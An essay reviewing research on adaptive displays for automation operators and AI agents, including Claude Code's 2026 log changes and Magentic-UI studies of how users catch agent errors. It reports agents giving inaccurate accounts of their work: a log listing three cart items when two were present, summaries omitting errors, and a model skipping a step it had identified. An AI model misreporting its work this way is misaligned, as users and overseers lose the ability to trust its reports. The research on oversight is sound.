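In *Adaptive Automation*, a review published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped them recognise and recover from automation failures. The systems worked better when they followed rules of etiquette like those of human crews. Most of this research concerns automation that changes how much of the work it does, so it applies only indirectly to displays.

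O'Hara and Higgins also found relatively few guidelines for the detailed design of adaptive systems. Their report does not officially fill this gap because, according to its disclaimer, it is neither legally binding nor regulatory guidance, although the NRC's regulatory offices may consider it when deciding whether to act.

### Keeping part of the screen constant

A display manager has less to explain if it controls less of the screen. Designers can bar it from removing core information, such as the current readings from every engine. Operators then don't have to wonder why one of these readings is present or absent.

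The best evidence for a permanent core is indirect. The naval display that dimmed aircraft and the extra toolbar in Microsoft Word both worked well, and both kept everything available even when the software chose wrongly. But neither experiment compared displays with and without a permanent core.

Designers have to choose the core readings before anyone knows what the emergency will be, and each reading they add brings back some of the clutter. The most important ones to include are raw readings that could reveal a mistake in the automation's advice, because a faulty model is likely to hide them. Designers can't identify all of these in advance, so a core reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

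Fixed positions, like those of Vista's panels, spare operators the time they lose when familiar items move. The evidence for this is more direct, because it comes from the experiments with changing menus and toolbars. But each closed panel needs an empty area to open into, or it will cover something, and a cockpit may not have the room.

### Marking what is hidden

Operators who can see that something is missing from the display are less likely to assume that all is well. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 could not tell how many checklists were still waiting. A counter would have shown them the number without adding any checklists to the screen, and might have led them to change strategy sooner.

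No experiment described so far isolates the effect of such a mark, and some related results are discouraging. Okamura and Yamada's permanent reliability indicator did little to change people's choices, and most participants in the convoy simulation by Jei and colleagues did not notice the cues. A small grey label reading "more data available" would probably work no better, especially if it were always visible.

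If the mark appeared only when the hidden information was important, the regress would return, because the display manager would have to judge importance. The absence of the mark would also become another misleading sign of safety. A better mark requires no such judgement. For example, "six messages held during take-off" gives the number of messages and the rule holding them back, so the operator can decide whether to look.

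The FAA recommends a related measure, temporarily highlighting data changed by an automatic update. This helps operators notice changes on the screen, but it cannot draw attention to a reading that remains hidden.

### Reaching the evidence in one step

A mark is of little use if the operator has to search several menus after seeing it. According to the FAA, when a decision aid uses processed data, the original data should be visible or accessible so the user can verify it. Data that is not critical to the operation can be available only on request.

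One-step access would also be the simplest way to follow the Army researchers' advice to show the rationale on demand. But many operators who can choose the level of detail never open the additional information, so access works best as a backup for an operator who already suspects something is wrong. It cannot make up for leaving something essential out of the permanent core.

The control should show the evidence first and then the reason it was hidden. A flight controller who suspects a leak needs the pressure trend immediately, and can find out later why the panel stayed closed. The control should also bypass the display manager, for example through a fixed button that opens the sensor readings directly. Otherwise, the same fault that hid the readings could prevent the operator from finding them.

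### Rules that operators can learn beforehand

If the adaptive layer follows a few simple rules, operators can learn them in training and need no explanation during the task. Aircraft already work partly this way. Mosier and colleagues report that some alerting systems suppress even critical alerts, including those for engine failures, during high-workload phases such as take-off to avoid distracting the pilots.

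Suppressing alerts during take-off is drastic, but pilots can know the rule and see for themselves when it applies. A pilot who has learned it will not treat a lack of alerts during take-off as proof that the engines are healthy, and can predict when the suppression should end. Such systems are in service, which shows that the approach is practical, although Mosier and colleagues give no figures on whether it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

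A simple rule can still be wrong for a particular situation. After Flight 32 landed, ECAM kept withholding messages because one engine would not shut down. But a crew who remembered the rule could have worked out from the running engine that messages were still being withheld. If ECAM had instead withheld messages based on an estimate of the crew's workload, they would not have known, because they could not have seen or checked the estimate.

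Unlike fixed rules, estimates of workload can distinguish a busy person from an idle one in the same situation. Dorneich (2012) describes a system that measured the workload of people on the move and combined it with the priority of each message and the state of the system to decide whether to interrupt them. When users were overloaded, managing the interruptions improved their performance on the main task but made them less aware of what was happening in their secondary tasks. A rule based on the phase of flight might also reduce this awareness, but the operator would at least know when to expect it.

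Publishing a rule helps only if operators can apply it from memory, which limits how finely the display can adapt. The workload model in the Army experiment was a fixed calculation, so Vogl and colleagues could have printed all 192 combinations in a manual, but no pilot could have used such a list during a flight.

The same experiment shows how a workload estimate can disagree with the operator's own rating. On average, the model's workload estimates were higher with voluntary handoffs than with forced ones (25.3 compared with 22.7 on its own scale), while the aviators' ratings were lower (5.1 compared with 5.5 out of 10). Neither difference was statistically significant. But if such a disagreement were real, showing operators the model's score would give them a reason to distrust the display manager without showing whether the score or their own rating was right.

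Designers could let fixed rules control anything critical to safety and use estimates only to time routine messages. A wrong estimate could then delay a minor update but could not hide an engine fault.

### Keeping a log

A log adds nothing to the screen during the task. The FAA recommends that users be able to print the screens a decision aid displayed, its rules and facts, the data it used and the hypotheses it tested. From these records, an investigator could often work out which items had been hidden. A log that also listed each hidden item, with the rule or threshold that kept it hidden, would make this easier.

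Such a record would have been useful after Flight 32, when the ATSB had to rebuild the sequence of events partly from the crew's memory. It could also help in routine operations, where operators seldom discover that a closed panel should have opened. Engineers could review the cases in which the automation's advice was wrong and count how often the display manager had shown the relevant evidence. This would measure the trigger's sensitivity to real faults, including ones nobody thought of during testing.

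Operators have no time to read a log during an emergency, so the log can only help improve the display for the next emergency. Even then, someone has to find out what the right advice would have been. If a wrong recommendation causes no visible harm, people may not realize that the hidden evidence recorded in the log mattered.

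## How do AI assistants and agents decide how much of their work to show?

An AI assistant answers a question or recommends a decision, while an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as searching websites or changing a program's files, often without supervision between steps. In both cases, the user has the operator's role because they decide whether to accept the result. An agent's log may be the only record of how it did the task, but it is often too long to read, even when the user isn't in a hurry.

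Developers choose most of what the screen shows by default, and users can change some settings. But the model also writes much of the text, so it does part of a display manager's work whenever it summarises what it has done.

| What the display can show | What the user can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely an error is | The model is confident and wrong |
| Explanation | Whether the reasoning makes sense | A wrong answer comes with plausible reasons |
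| Alternative answers | Whether another answer fits better | The right answer is not among them |
| Sources | Whether the evidence supports the answer | The agent missed a better source |
| Plan | Whether the approach suits the task | The agent carries out a good plan badly |
| Tool calls (requests to other software) and file changes | What the agent did | The important one is buried among hundreds |
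| Summary of reasoning or actions | The main steps, quickly | The summary omits or misreports the error |

Summaries are a particular problem with agents because a model that overlooks its own mistake will also leave it out of the summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asked a web-browsing agent to order a pizza, then added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart contained only two. Similarly, a display manager that relies on the same faulty model as the advice keeps evidence of the fault hidden.

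### Explanations that change with the model's confidence

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested an early form of adaptive explanation. In earlier studies, explanations had improved people's decisions, but the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

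The study had 1,626 online participants, about 100 of whom completed each version of each task. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw highlights on the words that supported the AI's answer, and others saw highlights for both possible answers.

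The adaptive version switched between these two explanations, highlighting only the evidence for the recommended answer when the AI's confidence was high and adding the evidence for the alternative when confidence was low. The threshold was the AI's median confidence, about 89% in both review tasks, so the evidence for the alternative appeared on half of the reviews. The law school questions used short written arguments instead of highlights.

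For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence 89%. Adding explanations, whether adaptive or fixed, did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks, even when a person wrote the explanations or chose the highlights.

In each review task, the AI was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews, and the adaptive version showed counter-evidence for seven of them, so the trigger was not the problem. The adaptive version also showed counter-evidence for 18 reviews that the AI had judged correctly. As intended, people who saw counter-evidence on low-confidence reviews agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only the supporting evidence. But they still had to work out the right answer themselves. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the display gave them too little help with this, and no help with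 the AI's confident mistakes. The confidence labels in the vehicle task had the same weakness.

Current models would do far better on these tasks, but their users would still have to find out what was wrong with a doubtful answer and would get less practice at it.

### Explanations that change with the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, in which the display responded to the trust users reported, had better results. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13–31%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Supporting explanations helped most when the AI overstated its confidence.

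These gains are not directly comparable with the null result of Bansal and colleagues, because Srinivasan and Thomason counted only decisions where the user had first disagreed with the AI. The percentages above also cover only moments of low or high trust, and the gains across all disagreements were smaller.

Their test with a real language model also shows a limit on what an assistant can disclose about its own errors. For each question, the model produced ten chains of reasoning. The most common answer became the recommendation, and its share of the ten became the confidence figure. If the user's trust was high, the program looked for a chain that had reached the other answer and showed it as a counter-explanation. If all ten chains agreed, it had none to show, so an over-trusting user would get no counter-explanation when the model was consistently wrong.

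Srinivasan and Thomason also warn that a system could use its estimate of trust to manipulate people, and they encourage developers to tell users when an assistant makes such estimates.

An adaptive explanation also has to do better than a plain confidence figure that is always visible. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of additional help. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people changed 46% of their initially right answers to wrong ones after seeing it. When the suggestion was right, they changed 42% of their initially wrong answers to right ones.

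Accuracy rose significantly among participants who saw the AI's confidence, but not among those who got questions from the AI meant to make them reflect. Only 18 people received each kind of help, and the paper is inconsistent about whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy. The result for confidence fits that of Bansal and colleagues, who found nothing significantly better than showing confidence.

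### Why long runs need more than a log

An assistant may explain its work in a paragraph, but an agent that works for hours can make hundreds of tool calls. Designers usually handle this with progressive disclosure, which shows only the most important items at first and the rest when the user asks. This form is an adaptable display because the user decides when to see more. In *Progressive Disclosure* (2026), Jakob Nielsen distinguishes it from adaptive menus because every item keeps a fixed place and only the amount shown changes.

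Nielsen, a usability consultant, recommends that an agent's main screen show the outcome and any action that needs approval, such as spending money or deleting files. The full log should be one click away. For long runs, he adds advice about timing:

- Before the run, the display should give the expected duration, a cost limit and the things the agent will not do.
- During the run, it should describe progress in terms of the task, such as an idea the agent has rejected, instead of counting downloads.
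- It should interrupt the user only for decisions that cannot wait, and collect other news into a digest.

This is design advice, and the main experiment that Nielsen cites for progressive disclosure tested a word processor. In 1984, Carroll and Carrithers blocked its advanced functions for beginners, who then learned the basic task faster and did better on a comprehension test. People with the full version spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restricted version prevented. The experiment supports hiding commands that beginners don't need, but it provides little evidence about hiding signs that an agent has made a mistake.

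Nielsen's recommendation to show the answer first and its uncertainty only on request also fits poorly with the experiments on AI advice, where the AI's confidence was among the most useful things on the screen. Showing it takes up very little space.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give the opposite advice in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They recommend displays that appear only under set conditions for simple situations with little uncertainty, and permanent displays for complex and uncertain ones. An agent's long run is usually complex and uncertain. They based their guidelines on a review of 120 articles and revised them after practitioners tried them, but did not test whether following them improves decisions.

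When an agent runs for days, designers can't choose in advance everything it should show the user. Nielsen expects the agent to decide what to bring up and what to leave for later. Progressive disclosure then becomes an adaptive display, and the user depends on the agent both to do the work and to report what went wrong.

### A coding agent that stopped naming files

The best-documented dispute over an agent's log concerns Claude Code, a terminal-based programming agent that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025. Cat Wu, its head of product, told Simon Willison in a 2026 interview that she had at first watched everything the agent tried to do and read every permission prompt very carefully.

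In early 2026, Anthropic shortened Claude's activity log by replacing file names with lines such as "Read 3 files". The technology site The Register reported the reaction under the headline *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* (2026).

Boris Cherny, a member of the Claude Code team, gave the reasons for the new display in a Hacker News discussion. When Claude Code came out, it could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but by the time he wrote, it often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users had complained about the amount of output, and terminals have little room and sometimes display text slowly. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it. He conceded that it had not worked for some of them.

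The objections were mostly about catching mistakes early. A chief technology officer said that words like "payment" can appear in several unrelated parts of a large program, so the agent may start by reading the wrong files. He wanted to see the file names for the first few seconds, after which he could safely turn to other work. Another user asked what use it was to know that the agent had read two files. The count was accurate but didn't show whether they were the right files. So a mark showing how much is hidden may not be enough for a user to judge whether to open the hidden material.

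Anthropic responded by changing the "verbose" setting to restore file names without adding the model's full reasoning. Some users still found it too wordy, and others were confused that a familiar setting had changed. According to Anthropic's changelog, a release on 18 February also put quotation marks around search patterns in the collapsed view.

The model's reasoning also became less visible. Anthropic's release notes for week 14 of 2026, around the start of April, list summaries of reasoning as off by default in interactive sessions, with a setting to restore them. Cherny said that most people didn't look at the reasoning and that omitting the summaries made the product respond faster. The change affected only the display, not how the model reasoned. But in the earlier Hacker News discussion, one user had described reading the reasoning to catch the model when it identified a necessary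 step and then skipped it. In May, customers at workshops in London pointed out that the reasoning text was gone, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Shopifreaks (2026).

By August, the most prominent complaint was about too much text. The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, reported that developers on two online forums found the prose of a newer model, Opus 5, unreadable. Anthropic's *Week 34 · August 17–21, 2026* notes list a "Concise" style added that week for the agent's answers. A user may want fewer paragraphs from the model and still want more file names from the software that runs it.

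None of this shows which display leads to better programs. People who comment on a change are rarely typical users, and Cherny gave no figures for the preference he reported. Most people ignore the reasoning, but that is a weak argument for removing it if the few who read it use it to prevent serious mistakes.

### Do people catch an agent's errors?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

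In the first study, participants ran the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of these participants noticed. The estimate appeared in the log among a lot of repetitive text.

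The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed whether the result met each requirement and which assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly assessed 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures are only suggestive. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong result because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a process that looks reasonable can still include a step that the agent did badly.

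For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. New participants judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the results were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
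| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist saved time, but people caught no more errors and felt surer of themselves when they missed one. Its green check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a check mark. The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit in catching errors. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have helped them equally with both displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

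Other evaluations give people an easier task. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a test in which eight people answered 14 or 15 prepared questions about each of two agent runs, using a new interface for one and an existing dashboard for the other. This measures how well people can find information when they are told what to look for, but users checking an agent's work usually have no list of questions to guide them.

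### When should an agent stop and ask?

A user who checks an agent's work only at the end may find that an early mistake has spoiled all the later steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents and found that most checked the result, looked back for the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Zhou and colleagues built a model that uses the expected time for this work to determine when the agent should pause for a check.

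A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. An agent takes 30 steps of one minute each, and each step has a chance *e* of going wrong. The user checks after every *k* steps. A check takes two minutes and finds every error, and the agent then repeats all the steps since the last check. The average total time in minutes is

(30 / *k*) × (*k* + 2) / (1 − *e*)^*k*

| User checks after | 2% errors per step | 0.2% errors per step |
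|---|---|---|
| Every step | 92 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Every 10 steps | 44 minutes | 37 minutes |
| All 30 steps | 59 minutes | 34 minutes |

Checking every ten steps is much faster than checking once at the end with the less reliable agent, but slightly slower with the more reliable one.

In an experiment with 48 people, the checks that Zhou and colleagues scheduled cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The researchers had in mind agents that succeeded on only about 30% of certain multi-step tests. More reliable agents would need fewer checks to save time, but extra checks may still be useful before actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

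The calculation also assumes that the user finds the error at each check. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study missed almost half of the wrong results, even though their only task was to judge the results. A pause gives users a chance to catch a mistake before it spreads, but they still need a display that helps them see it.

### From trained operators to ordinary users

Much of the evidence on adaptive displays comes from pilots, naval personnel and other trained operators, who usually know what a correct result looks like. People who use agents often decide this during the task. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study accepted five of six recipes as good enough, and others changed what they wanted after seeing the options. Vista's designers proposed a display manager that calculates which information could change the user's decision. For these users, it would need to know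 preferences they haven't yet formed.

Operators can also learn a display's rules in training and rely on them for years. Claude Code's defaults, however, changed several times in 2026, so a user who had learned in January what it meant when the screen showed little output could be wrong by April. Many agent users also start a task, do something else and come back later, whereas an air-defence operator watches the situation develop. Even the agent studies probably overestimate how well ordinary users check an agent's work, because their participants worked in technology and knew their checking was being tested.

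Users also differ more in how they read a display. Users of the naval display could still glance at the dimmed aircraft. In the Hacker News discussion, a blind developer explained that screen reader users can't glance at text, because the software reads out every line in order. The collapsed log gave him too little information to trust the agent, and he expected the verbose setting to bury the file names in other text. He asked for a setting that added only the file names and search patterns.
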